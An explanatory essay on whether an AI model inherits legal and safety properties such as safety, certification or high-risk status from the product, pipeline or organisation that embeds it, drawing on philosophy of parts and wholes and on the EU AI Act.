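# Whether an AI model inherits legal and safety properties from the system that embeds it

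## What a model is, what a system is, and what inheriting a property would mean

An AI model is the trained part of an AI product that turns input into an answer. The product might be a chatbot, a translation service or a program that sorts job applications. It also includes other software, such as an interface, settings, filters, document stores and sometimes tools for acting on other computers. Often one company trains the model, another builds the product, and a third organization, such as a bank, school or hospital, uses the product in its work.

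Products and organisations have properties that matter to courts, regulators and engineers. A product may legally count as a medical device, a company is a legal person that can own things, owe duties and be sued, and a machine may have a long record of safe operation. The question is whether a model acquires any of these properties by being embedded in something that has them. For example, a hospital that bought a certified product may not be running a certified model. The answer depends first on what counts as the model, and then on the property and the reason for ascribing it.

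### Where the model ends

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for definitions of the two terms. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", many of which rely on the word "system". They propose their own definitions, limited to today's neural networks. A model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture needed to compute with them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from an environment and delivers outputs to it, and the configuration that connects these with any other components. In this sense, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system, an example from the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-backed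 survey of the science.

Officials do not agree on what "model" and "system" mean. Sun and colleagues trace most of the official wording back to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which in 2019 used "model" in an older sense taken from a standard AI textbook. In that sense, a model is a program's representation of its surroundings, such as a running estimate of what is happening to the food in a closed fridge. The model only predicts, and another part of the program decides what to do. In a 2024 memorandum, the OECD described a model as a "core component" that draws inferences from inputs, which fits a large language model much better. But it also kept the older sense, and conceded that "different interpretations of the word 'model' exist".

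Under the EU AI Act, a model is a component that needs something more, such as a user interface, before it becomes a system. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the state's law on developers of the largest models, instead defines an "artificial intelligence model" as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which is very nearly how the EU defines an AI *system*. But the statute does not use the term consistently. Elsewhere in it, a developer "deploys" a model by offering it for, among other things, "combination with other software", which only makes sense if the model is one part among several.

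Companies also use the term loosely. OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and switched to "System Card" from GPT-4 onward, while Google DeepMind kept "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro, although that document also covers product-level safety filtering. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the outside reviewers could not tell whether the "AI model" in the safety case (a structured argument that something is safe enough for a stated use) meant the language model alone or also its memory, tools and guardrails.

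Whether a model inherits properties from its system is an open question only under the narrow definition of "model". If the term also covers the filters and the interface, much of what is true of the system is true of the model by definition, and nothing is left to inherit.

### Sorting the borderline elements

Sun and colleagues built their test from the OECD's 2024 description and simplified it to two conditions. Something belongs to the model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters.

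**Weights** clearly meet the test because they are the trained parameters and normally stay fixed once the model is in use. **Architecture** doesn't strictly meet it, since it isn't trained, but Sun and colleagues include it because weights can't compute anything without a specification of which operations to perform with them. By architecture, they mean the exact layout of operations, not a broad family such as "transformer".

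A user's **prompt** is not part of the model, because it is data that passes through it. **Activations**, the intermediate results of each calculation, are not part of it either, even though engineers often say "model activations". The **temperature** setting, which helps determine the candidate chosen as output, is also outside the model because it contains no parameters.

The **system prompt** is harder to classify. It is a standing set of instructions that the integrator (the party building the model into a product) supplies along with each user's message, and it can drastically change how the system behaves. It still belongs to the system, because it contains no trained parameters. A court in Shanghai drew a similar line in September 2025, when it convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material for profit. They had built the app on another company's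 model and argued that the capacity for sexual content came with it. The court looked instead at how they had changed the system prompts, configured the safety constraints and designed the interaction. They have since appealed. Sun and colleagues' definitions would also place these changes in the system, but they only identify where a change was made, and whether that settles who is to blame is a separate question.

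A **retrieval database** holds documents or records that the system looks up while it runs. It contains no trained parameters, so it too is outside the model. Sun and colleagues leave open whether it is always part of the *system*, since an integrator may query someone else's records. The distinction between database and model can matter legally, as the case of the facial recognition company Clearview AI shows. A US settlement restricted access to its database of faceprints but did not restrict its recognition algorithm, while European regulators objected to the entire process, starting with the collection of photographs.

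Sun and colleagues treat training data differently, as falling "within the scope of the model" because it shaped the parameters. This is looser than the rest of their scheme, since the data is not in the file and their own two conditions would exclude it. They need only the weaker claim that a complaint about training data is a complaint about the model. When Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in 2023, partly over personal data used in training, its order applied to the service, but changes to the service could not by themselves remove anything from the parameters.

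An **output filter** checks what the model produces and blocks or alters some of it. A filter made of fixed rules, such as a list of forbidden words, clearly belongs to the system. But many filters are themselves trained classifiers, and Sun and colleagues are inconsistent about where filters belong. Their summary table puts filters inside the model "in some cases", but they later call filters and guardrails system-level components. Their rule for counting models resolves the inconsistency. Under that rule, trained parts make up one model when they jointly produce a single inference and cannot produce it separately. A trained filter makes its own inference ("this text is harmful"), so it is better to count it as a separate model in the same system.

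By that rule, a **fine-tuning adapter** is part of the model. An adapter is a small set of additional trained parameters that a developer attaches to an existing model to specialise it, without changing the original weights. It works only by adjusting that model's calculations.

This sorting has little to do with what people care about. An integrator who rewrites the system prompt leaves the model unchanged, while one who attaches a tiny adapter changes it, even if the new prompt alters the answers far more. The test is therefore a poor guide to when a change should trigger new legal duties, which Sun and colleagues do not claim to settle. Its large advantage here is that one could determine whether two products contain the same model by comparing files.

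### Three kinds of whole

Models sit inside products, inside pipelines and inside organisations.

A product is what a customer buys or uses, such as ChatGPT. A pipeline is a chain of software components, often from different suppliers, in which one component's output becomes another's input. AI agents, which combine a model with memory, planning software and tools, are usually pipelines. In its published answers on the AI Act, the European Commission treats an agent as typically a system, because it will usually have some kind of interface. A pipeline can change without any action by its owner. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that the supplier of a proprietary model may update it without the system's owner having any control over the change.

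An organisation embeds a model when its staff use the model in their own work, whether or not the organisation sells anything built on it. The Californian statute, as copied in AGORA, requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks from internal use of their own models and to send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

A model can be inside several systems at once. For example, it may be one step in a pipeline that runs a product used in a hospital. Each of these has properties that the others lack. The hospital is a legal person, while the product may be a medical device. So any question about whether the model inherits from "the system around it" has to specify which system and which property.

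### What inheriting would be

A model inherits a property from a whole when the model is part of the whole, the whole has the property, the model has the property, and the model has it **because** it is part of a whole that has it. In most mistaken claims of inheritance, the first two conditions hold and the other two are only assumed.

For example, if a thief drives off with a car, the engine is stolen because the car is, so it inherits that property. If the car is a taxi, the engine is not a taxi, so it does not inherit that property. The car is heavy partly because the engine is heavy, so the engine *contributes* to the property without inheriting it. If the seats and the bodywork are both black, they may be black for separate reasons, in which case neither inherits its color from the other.

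People confuse contribution with inheritance most often when they talk about safety. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critique from the system safety engineering tradition, accepts that a single component can be reliable but argues that safety is a property of the broader system in which the component works. If so, a reliable model may help make a product safe, but it would not follow that the model is safe because the product is.

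It is easier to miss that a model and a system each have a property independently when the property is legal. A regulator may impose one set of duties on models and another on products. A model and the product containing it would then both be regulated, but the model's duties would apply even if nobody had built the product.

Unlike engines, models can be copied exactly, so comparing copies can show whether a property is relational. Two copies with the same parameters and architecture share every property that depends on those alone. If only one copy has a property, it must have that property through its relations to other things. But a relational property is not necessarily inherited. A copy behind an output filter differs from a copy without one, but it did not inherit the property of sitting behind a filter, because the product does not have that property. Copies that share a property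 may also have each inherited it from a different product. Deciding whether a property is inherited therefore still requires finding what gives the copy that property.

### The hospital referral product

Suppose a company builds a product that ranks emergency hospital referrals by urgency, using a general-purpose model trained by another firm. An output filter made of fixed rules checks each ranking, and a clinician must sign it off before the hospital acts on it. The company is the integrator, the firm that trained the model is the model developer, and the hospital, which uses the finished system in its own work, is the deployer.

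The filter is outside the model by Sun and colleagues' test. So is the clinician, but it is less clear whether she is part of the *system*. Under the OECD's 2019 account, a human could be the part of a system that acts on the world, so a bank employee who approves loans might belong to a credit-scoring system.

The model developer also sells the same model through a bare programming interface, which takes in text from a customer's software and returns the model's output. That customer gets no ranking rules, filter or clinician. "Bare" is a slight idealisation, because on Sun and colleagues' definition a model with any working interface is already on its way to being a system. However, the EU AI Act lists programming interfaces among the ways of putting a *model* on the market, and Bengio and colleagues count such access as "model release". *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication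 Norms* (2025) warns researchers that a website demonstration can also count as an AI system, and that uploading a model to certain repositories might turn it into one. The example only needs the second copy to have as little around it as possible.

The comparison assumes that both customers use the same version of the model at all times and that the integrator has attached no adapter, which would put a different model in the hospital. The adapted model might well still be general-purpose, since *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) keeps that label for a general-purpose model fine-tuned for a single prediction task. "Copy" here means the model as one customer uses it. Both customers may be sending requests to one set of weights on the developer's servers, in which case any difference between the copies cannot lie in the weights.

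We can ask three questions about the copy in the hospital product, and again about the copy behind the bare interface. Is it regulated, and as what? Who is responsible when something goes wrong? Is it safe?

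## Philosophical accounts of how parts get properties from wholes

The simplest argument for inheritance is that the hospital's referral product is safe and the model is part of the product, so the model is safe. The argument has the same form if "lawful", "certified" or "reliable" replaces "safe".

The fallacy of division is inferring that a part has a property because the whole has it, without a reason to think the property carries over. The fallacy of composition is the reverse mistake, such as calling a system safe because each of its components is safe. Finocchiaro (2015), in *The Fallacy of Composition*, complains that writers often confuse the two. The confusion matters here because someone can know that safe components sometimes make an unsafe system and still assume that a safe system must have safe components.

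People also tend to notice whichever fallacy leads to a conclusion they dislike. ICAR's *Composition and Division*, a reference entry on argumentation, illustrates this with a quarrel about alcohol. Teetotallers argue that because drinking a lot makes people sick, a single drink does too. More permissive people start from a single drink being healthy and conclude that drinking more is also healthy. Each side accuses the other of a fallacy.

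### The missing premise

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst, in *The fallacies of composition and division*, compare two arguments about a chair. "This chair is white, so its legs are white" seems fine, while "this chair is heavy, so its lining is heavy" does not. Yet both have the same form:

1. The whole has property P.
2. Therefore every part of the whole has P.
3. This thing is a part of the whole.
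4. Therefore this thing has P.

The step from 2 and 3 to 4 is valid. The problem is the step from 1 to 2, which speakers usually leave out.

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst treat a fallacy as a breach of the rules of reasonable discussion. One of those rules requires an argument to be valid, or to become valid once the speaker adds the unstated premises. So showing that an argument commits the fallacy of division does not refute its conclusion, and the model may well be safe. But anyone who infers this from the product's safety needs a further premise explaining why safety in particular passes from this product to this part.

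A property of the whole can be evidence that the part has it too, though not proof. If the referral product has run for years without harming anyone, the hospital has learned that the filter and the clinician can handle the model's mistakes, but not how many mistakes the model makes.

### Van Eemeren and Garssen's test

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst propose two conditions for a property to pass between whole and part, and van Eemeren and Garssen (2009) keep both in *The fallacies of composition and division revisited*. The property must be absolute, meaning that one can tell whether a thing has it without comparing that thing with others or with a standard. It must also be independent of structure, meaning that it does not depend on how the parts fit together. "Green" meets both conditions, so a tin of green peas contains peas that are green. Most properties that matter for AI products fail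 at least one of these conditions.

| Property | Absolute? | Independent of structure? | Does it pass to the parts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Yes | Yes | Yes, in principle |
| Heavy | No | Yes | No |
| Expensive | No | No | No |
| Poisonous | Yes | No | No |
| Safe | Usually not | No | No |
| Licensed as a taxi | Arguably | Yes | No, although the test suggests it should |

"Heavy" is relative because a heavy chair is heavy for a chair, and a different standard applies to linings. A weight of eight kilograms involves no comparison with other chairs, and it would stay the same if someone took the chair apart and stacked the pieces. The legs of an eight-kilogram chair still don't weigh eight kilograms, because the chair's weight is a sum and the legs supply only some of it. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst class words for weight and size as relative, which correctly implies that the legs don't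 share the chair's weight but doesn't really explain why.

Cost fails both conditions. A chair designed by Rietveld can be expensive even though its materials are cheap. Similarly, a hospital might pay a lot for the referral product while each request to the model costs the integrator pennies, because the price also covers the ranking rules, the support staff and the integrator's legal risk.

Safety is relative in ordinary use. An error rate that is acceptable in a film recommender would be unacceptable in emergency medicine. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst might dispute this, since they list a hotel's being "fire-risky" among the absolute properties. Even if safety were absolute, it would not automatically transfer between a whole and its parts, because it also depends on structure. They use table salt, a compound of sodium and chlorine, to show that deadly parts can make a harmless whole.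 The same example shows why division can fail, since sodium and chlorine are not safe to eat on their own even though salt is.

The test works less well for legal properties. An official can find out whether a car has a taxi licence by checking a register, without comparing it with any other car, and rearranging the seats does not normally revoke the licence. This suggests that being licensed is absolute and independent of structure, so by the test the engine should be licensed too, but it isn't. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst could reply that a legal status always involves a norm, and that their definition of "relative" covers comparison with a "standard, norm or criterion". But applying the word "white" also takes a criterion, so this reply may make every property relative. The two conditions work poorly for properties that people assign and fairly well for physical ones, though even a white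 chair may have grey screws.

Wording alone does not show whether a property transfers between a whole and its parts. "Irresolute" sounds like the same property whether it describes a cabinet or a minister, but an irresolute cabinet may consist of resolute ministers who want different things. The 2009 paper also characterises the two fallacies as forms of "strategic maneuvering", which roughly means trying to win an argument while still appearing reasonable. A vendor who advertises that its model "powers certified hospital products" may be telling the truth while leaving the reader to infer, fallaciously, that the model itself is certified.

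### Is a system's safety the sum of its parts' safety?

The mass of the eight-kilogram chair is the sum of its parts' masses. In *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, Wimsatt (2006) asks when properties add up this way, building on a distinction by the biologist Richard Levins. In an aggregate system, the properties of the whole are statistics of the parts, such as a total or an average. In a composed system, such as an electronic circuit, the arrangement of the parts matters, but an engineer can still specify each part completely by studying it alone. In an evolved system, the parts have developed together and may not be clearly separable.

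Wimsatt writes the property of the whole as a function of the properties of its parts. In simplified form, for a system S with parts s₁ to sₘ, P(S) = F(p(s₁), p(s₂), …, p(sₘ)). The property is a mere aggregate if it meets four conditions:

1. **Intersubstitution.** Rearranging the parts, or swapping them for equivalent ones, leaves the property unchanged.
2. **Size scaling.** Adding or removing parts changes at most the amount of the property.
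3. **Decomposition and reaggregation.** Dividing the system into groups of parts and recombining the groups leaves the property unchanged.
4. **Linearity.** The parts neither help nor hinder one another in producing the property.

Few properties meet all four conditions. Mass is the only example in Wimsatt's table that does. Volume fails because salt dissolved in water takes up less room than the salt and water did separately. The stability of a pile of rocks fails every condition, unless someone only swaps a rock for an exact duplicate.

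A chain of amplifiers seems to meet the conditions for an aggregate, but only if the amplifiers stand in a single line and each multiplies every signal by its own fixed factor. The total amplification is then the product of the factors, whatever their order. (An aggregate doesn't have to be a literal sum.) If an engineer wires some of the amplifiers in parallel, or uses real ones, which distort very weak and very strong signals, the arrangement starts to matter. Wimsatt blames some engineering design failures on unexamined assumptions of this kind.

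Simple safety calculations often have the same form as the amplifier chain. Suppose that out of 10,000 urgent referrals, the model ranks 200 too low. If the filter stops half of these errors and the clinician catches nine in ten of the rest, 200 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 10 errors get through.

This assumes that the clinician catches nine in ten of the errors that reach her, whatever they are. But a filter made of fixed rules probably stops the most glaring errors, which she would have caught anyway. Without the filter, she would catch 180 of the 200 errors and miss 20. If the 100 errors that the filter stops are all among those 180, she catches the other 80 and still misses 20. She may also read less carefully because she knows the filter is there. If she then catches only 70 of the 100 errors that reach her, 30 get through, and the product is less safe than it would be without the filter. So the product's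 safety fails the linearity condition.

It also fails intersubstitution. If the integrator replaced the model with another that makes 200 errors in 10,000, but of a kind the filter's rules don't cover, more patients would be harmed. Moving the filter in front of the model, where it would check the referral letters instead of the rankings, would also change the result, even though the parts would be the same.

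Reaggregation fails for a similar reason. If one team tested the model together with the filter and another tested the clinician, nobody could calculate the product's safety from the two scores alone, because the clinician's score depends on which errors the testers showed her.

It is less clear whether safety meets the size scaling condition. If safety is a rate of harm, removing the filter changes the amount of the property but not its kind. But if safety means that the rate is below some acceptable limit, removing one part can make a safe product unsafe. Wimsatt finds that the critical mass of nuclear material also fails size scaling, and there a small change in quantity can decide whether a chain reaction sustains itself.

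Wimsatt calls a property emergent if it fails any of these conditions, though it can still be explained by the system's parts and their arrangement. An electronic oscillator's oscillation is emergent in this sense because none of its components oscillates alone, yet engineers can calculate its frequency from the components and the wiring. Researchers can likewise call safety emergent and still study how much of it depends on the model. Wimsatt also warns that the four conditions may overlap, so the number of conditions a property fails matters little.

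The failures rule out assigning the model a fixed share of the product's safety. How much the model contributes depends on the filter and the clinician, and in the example the clinician's performance also depends on the filter. In Levins's terms, the product stops being a neatly composed system once one of its parts adapts to the others. Even if safety added up across parts as mass does, the argument from whole to part would still fail, as it does for the legs of the chair.

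Wimsatt notes that biologists often describe genes as having properties that belong to the cell around them, and describe fitness as a property of an organism when it is a relation between the organism and its environment. An engineer who calls a model safe may be making the same mistake, or the model may really have a property that depends on its surroundings.

### The key and the lock

A disposition is a property concerning what a thing would do in certain circumstances. A glass is fragile because it would break if someone struck it, even if nobody ever does. Jennifer McKitrick argued in "A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions" (2003) that some of a thing's dispositions depend on its surroundings.

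McKitrick's best-known case comes from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker. A key has the power to open a certain front door. If someone changes the lock, the key loses that power, even though it is a perfect duplicate of the key as it was before. McKitrick concludes that the power is extrinsic, or relational.

Another of her cases is a city that an enemy could bomb from the air. Engineers build a defence system outside the city that shoots down every hostile plane. The city is no longer vulnerable, though nobody has altered the city itself.

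According to Park's *Against Extrinsic Dispositions* (2017), McKitrick offers four marks of a disposition. It has a characteristic outcome, certain circumstances typically bring that outcome about, a statement about what *would* happen is typically true of the thing that has the disposition, and people can name it with a phrase like "the disposition to break". "Safe" fits these marks awkwardly because its outcome is that nothing bad happens. "Dangerous" fits them better. The outcome is harm to patients, the circumstances are use on real referrals, and the statement is that patients would be harmed if a hospital relied on the model's rankings.

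By McKitrick's reasoning, the copy of the model in the referral product may not be dangerous, because the filter and the clinician would stop its errors. If the customer with the bare interface also used the model to rank emergency referrals, and acted on the output unchecked, that customer's copy would be dangerous. The two copies are duplicates, so safety in this sense is extrinsic.

Many philosophers have held that all dispositions are intrinsic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists David Armstrong, D. H. Mellor, George Molnar and Alexander Bird among them. David Lewis gave the view its standard form, that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. Defenders of this view have to explain away the example of a key, whose power to open a door seems to depend on the lock.

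Molnar argues that the key was only ever disposed to open locks of a certain *type*, so it keeps that disposition when someone changes the lock. Shoemaker himself thought that "disposed to open my front door" does not name a genuine property.

Park argues instead that the key keeps its disposition to open this very door, because it would open the door if someone put the old lock back. He compares the key to a glass, which is fragile even if it never breaks. He likewise argues that the city remains vulnerable, because it would be vulnerable if an enemy destroyed its defences. But by this reasoning every key has the disposition to open every door, because it would open any door if someone first fitted a matching lock. Saying that the city *would be* vulnerable without its defences also suggests that it is not vulnerable now.

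Park has a better point about causes. The key's shape and hardness explain everything it does to a lock, and changing the lock on the door changes nothing about the key. An extrinsic disposition therefore seems to explain nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless sides with McKitrick, on the ground that it is hard to dismiss all of her cases as spurious, including weight, visibility and recognisability.

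Some of this disagreement may be about what to call a disposition. Friend and Kimpton-Nye distinguish dispositions, which are properties we ascribe to things that are disposed to act in certain ways, from powers, which philosophers posit to explain why things act as they do. On this distinction, "the model in the hospital is safe" could be a true description even though no power inside the model makes it true. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, describes another option, which he credits to C. B. Martin: dispositions can come in pairs, so that two things are each disposed to respond to the other and produce a result together. The model, the filter and the clinician jointly produce a safe ranking, as the key and the lock jointly open the door.

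Molnar's reply also suggests that a model developer could usefully claim, "This model's rankings are safe when a certain type of filter and a clinician check them." That could be true of every copy of the model, wherever it is. It describes only the model, just as a description of a key's shape describes only the key. But it is a much weaker claim than "this model is safe", and it doesn't establish whether a given customer has the filter or the clinician.

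The output filter resembles another case from this literature, a fragile glass in a well-packed box. The glass would not break if someone dropped the box. Many philosophers say the glass is still fragile and the packing only masks its fragility. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen say the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck *without* the packing. Both sides agree about what would happen to the glass with or without the packing.

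Ordinary language distinguishes a thing's own tendencies from the risk it poses in its surroundings more clearly for poisons than for models. Cyanide in a locked cabinet is still poisonous but does not endanger anyone. People call a model "safe" to mean either that it tends to make few harmful errors, which is true of every copy, or that nobody is likely to come to harm where the model is now.

If "safe" refers to the tendency, the hospital's copy can't have got it from the product, because the copy behind the bare interface has it to the same degree. If "safe" means that nobody is likely to come to harm, the hospital's copy can be safe because of the product, but it will lose that property when it leaves the product. In either sense, the hospital's record offers the other customer no reassurance except as evidence about the model's errors, which the filter and the clinician will have partly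 hidden.

### What a part does for the whole

A model can also acquire a function from the system around it. Robert Cummins gave the standard account in "Functional Analysis" (1975). He explains what a system can do by what its parts can do and how they fit together. A part's function is whatever it does that helps explain what the system can do. The heart functions as a pump in the circulatory system because its pumping helps explain how the system carries oxygen around the body. The heart also makes a thumping noise, but that is not its function there because the noise plays no part in the explanation.

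A part's function in this sense is relative to the system that contains it. In the referral product, the model functions as a ranker of referrals, because its rankings help explain how the product gets urgent patients seen first. The copy of the model behind the bare interface might function as a translator. The weights contain the capacities that make both functions possible, but not the functions themselves.

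The model contributes to the product's ability to get patients seen in the right order, but it doesn't inherit that ability, because it can't do this without a clinician. It can, however, gain a new description from its place in the product, such as "triage model".

Cummins thought it worth explaining a system's capacity by the functions of its parts only when the parts do simpler or different things from the whole and their organisation explains much of what the whole can do. Some AI products fail this test because they add little to the model beyond branding and a text box. The product's capacity is then nearly the model's own, so describing the model's function within the product explains very little.

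The best-known objection to Cummins's account concerns parts that don't work. In "In Defense of Proper Functions" (1989), Ruth Millikan pointed out that a diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, which is why doctors call it defective. Cummins ties a part's function to what it can do, so he can't easily say that such a heart is failing at its function. Millikan instead derives functions from history. On her account, hearts are for pumping because earlier hearts pumped, and that pumping is why hearts still exist.

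A general-purpose model has two relevant histories. The developer trained it to follow many kinds of instructions, and the integrator later chose it to rank referrals. If it ranks them badly, it is failing at the function the integrator chose it for, but judged by what the developer trained it to do, it may be a sound model that somebody put to the wrong use. The integrator and the developer could each appeal to one of these histories in a dispute over a bad ranking. Both histories help determine what people will count as a fault in the model, but neither makes it safe or unsafe.

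### Statuses that people assign

A banknote works as money only because people accept it as money, whereas a heart pumps whether or not anyone agrees that it does. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), John Searle analysed cases like the banknote with the formula "X counts as Y in context C". For example, notes that the Bureau of Engraving and Printing issues (X) count as money (Y) in the United States (C). Searle called the resulting roles status functions. They typically bring rights and duties, and a thing can perform them only because a community collectively accepts that it has the status.

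This explains, as van Eemeren and Garssen's test could not, why the engine of a taxi is not a taxi. The licensing rule applies to cars, not engines, regardless of how the parts are arranged or how the engine compares with others. It also explains how exact duplicates can differ in legal status. A forged banknote that is physically identical to a real one still isn't money, because it did not come from the right source.

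An item can have a status under a rule without anyone considering that item separately. In one of Searle's examples, a banknote falls through a crack in the floor of the printing works, and nobody ever sees or uses it. It is still money because the accepted rule covers every note of its kind. Similarly, a model could have a legal status that its developer has never thought about, if a rule covers models of its kind.

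Searle's formula also applies in layers, so what counts as Y under one rule can be the X of another. Certain sounds count as an English sentence, uttering the sentence can count as making a promise, and the promise can count as entering a contract. A rule can therefore take "part of a thing with status Y" as its X, which is how a legal status passes from a whole to its parts. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations (1961), for example, makes the premises of an embassy immune from search and extends the immunity to the furnishings. A desk in the embassy is immune both because it is there and because states agreed to include furnishings.

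Barry Smith objected to Searle's account on the grounds that some statuses have no object that bears them. The money in a bank account may be only an entry in a record, and a company is not any particular building or group of people. In *Making the Social World* (2010), Searle accepted that a community can create such a status by declaration. The objection matters more for the company that embeds a model, and for whether that company is an agent in its own right, than for the model, which is an identifiable thing to which a rule can apply.

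This account does not extend to safety. A community can give a product the status of "certified safe" by accepting a rule about who issues certificates, but whether patients come to harm depends on the rankings, the filter and the clinician.

### Three grounds for sharing a property

The argument from product to model lacked a premise to justify the step from the whole to this part. At least three premises could justify that step.

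**The property holds of every part.** If the whole referral product runs in a data centre in Frankfurt, so does the model, because the model is part of the product. This inference is valid whether or not the model inherited its location from the product. Safety and legal status rarely hold of every part, but a claim can be worded to cover every part. A buyer can conclude that the model has passed a security check from "every component of this product has passed a security check", but not from "this product has passed a security check".

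**The part has the property only while it is in place.** If the hospital's network blocks every connection from outside, nobody can reach the referral product from the internet. The same is true of the hospital's copy of the model, provided that it runs on that network and not on the developer's servers. The model shares this property with the product because of where it runs, so a copy that an employee takes home on a laptop loses it. Anyone who calls a model safe for this reason needs to name the surroundings that make it safe and check that they are still in place.

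**A rule assigns the property to the part.** The embassy desk has immunity because of such a rule. Whether a part keeps the property after someone removes it depends on the rule. The desk loses its immunity when the embassy sells it and the buyer takes it away, because the Convention covers the furnishings of the premises. An engine from a stolen car is normally still stolen after the thief sells it separately. Comparing copies of the part won't show which kind of rule applies, so one has to read the rule. A legislature can also amend the rule, and so change a model's legal status without anyone changing the model or the product.

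## How the embedding product decides the legal category

The EU AI Act covers both products and models, but a product's legal category mostly doesn't pass to the model inside it. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025) summarizes the Act as regulating AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The hospital's copy of the model therefore falls under two sets of rules, and only one of them depends on the referral product.

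### How a system becomes high-risk

"High-risk" is the Act's category for systems that companies may sell only if they meet extensive requirements, such as risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. Article 6 sets out two ways a system can fall into this category.

Under Article 6(2) of the Act, a system is high-risk if its provider intends it for one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. The provider is the party that puts the system on the market or into use under its own name. According to the law firm Jones Day's briefing *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk Under the AI* (2026), regulators find the intended purpose in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A product that ranks emergency referrals by urgency, and that its maker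 sells to hospitals for that purpose, is one of the clearest cases under Annex III.

The integrator might claim the exemption in Article 6(3) for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only do preparatory work for a human. But the exemption never covers systems that profile people, and predicting how urgently a particular patient needs care probably counts as profiling. The clinician's sign-off may make the product much safer, but it doesn't change the product's legal category either. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports the European Commission's position that the law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but that this oversight has no bearing on whether a system is high-risk.

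The route in Article 6(1) depends on older EU product laws, listed in Annex I, that cover medical devices, toys, lifts and other goods. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment, which is a check by an outside body. The referral product informs decisions about treatment, so it is probably a medical device that needs this check. It would then be high-risk by both routes.

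Both routes to high-risk status in Article 6 apply only to AI systems, and the Act has no category of high-risk model. The hospital's copy of the model is therefore part of a high-risk system but is not itself classified as high-risk.

### Safety components

The term "safety component" is the closest the Act comes to classifying a part by the product that contains it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, revised the term in July 2026. A component still qualifies if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure would endanger people's health and safety or their property. The Omnibus adds that a component fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate such risks. According to the preamble, the "mere fact" that an AI system operates inside a regulated product does not mean that it fulfils a safety function.

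Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, take three examples about lifts from the Commission's draft guidelines. A system that monitors cable wear and stops the lift when the wear becomes dangerous is a safety component because that is its purpose. A system that controls how fast the doors close has another purpose, but it is also a safety component because people could get hurt if it malfunctioned. A system that chooses the order of the stops is not a safety component. All three could be in the same lift, so the lift's own status can't explain the difference. But the first two wouldn't be safety components if they weren't part of a lift. Being a safety component is a relational property, and the part doesn't inherit it from the lift, because the lift isn't a safety component of anything.

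It is unclear how much the Omnibus narrowed the category. Euronews (2026) reported that manufacturers welcomed the change and consumer advocates were suspicious of it. Under the new Article 6(1a), a system used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, user assistance, performance optimisation and the like is not a safety component. But Article 6(1b) restores any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, a test already in the original Act, so the lift doors remain covered. The change probably helps most the makers of software that couldn't hurt anyone, who had worried that being inside a regulated product was enough to put it in the category. Article 6(1c) helps a smaller group. If a product needs an outside check only for a reason such as radio interference, that check no longer counts towards making its AI component high-risk.

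The legislature also moved machinery to a different part of Annex I. An AI system that protects the operator of an industrial press can still be high-risk under Article 6(1), so Euronews overstates the change when it describes machinery as "entirely carved out" of the Act. But most of the Act's duties no longer apply to the system directly, and the Commission has to write equivalent ones into the machinery rules by August 2028. The move changed the system's legal position even though nobody had altered the system or the press.

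The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties, which now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk through Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk through Annex I. The amended text gives no separate date for a product that falls under both, so the integrator should probably plan for the earlier one. A system already on the market by the date that applies to it stays outside the high-risk regime until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An integrator that replaced the model with a newer one in 2029 might therefore bring the whole product under the high-risk duties for the first time.

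### The duties that belong to the model

Articles 51 to 55 deal with general-purpose AI models. The provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties have applied since August 2025, and The Legal 500 notes that the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

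The Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rough test. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Actual ability overrides the test, so a model that can only transcribe speech is outside the category even if its training took 10²⁴ operations. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its provider must then also evaluate the model, mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack.

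None of this refers to the product around the model, so the hospital's copy and the copy behind the bare interface have the same status. Safeguards don't change that status either. A developer can contest a systemic-risk classification, but the Commission will not accept the argument that existing or planned mitigations have removed the risk. It considers mitigations part of how the developer manages a risk the model still poses.

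Under Recital 97, the rules for general-purpose models still apply after a model becomes part of a system. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law, and they guide its interpretation but create no duties of their own.

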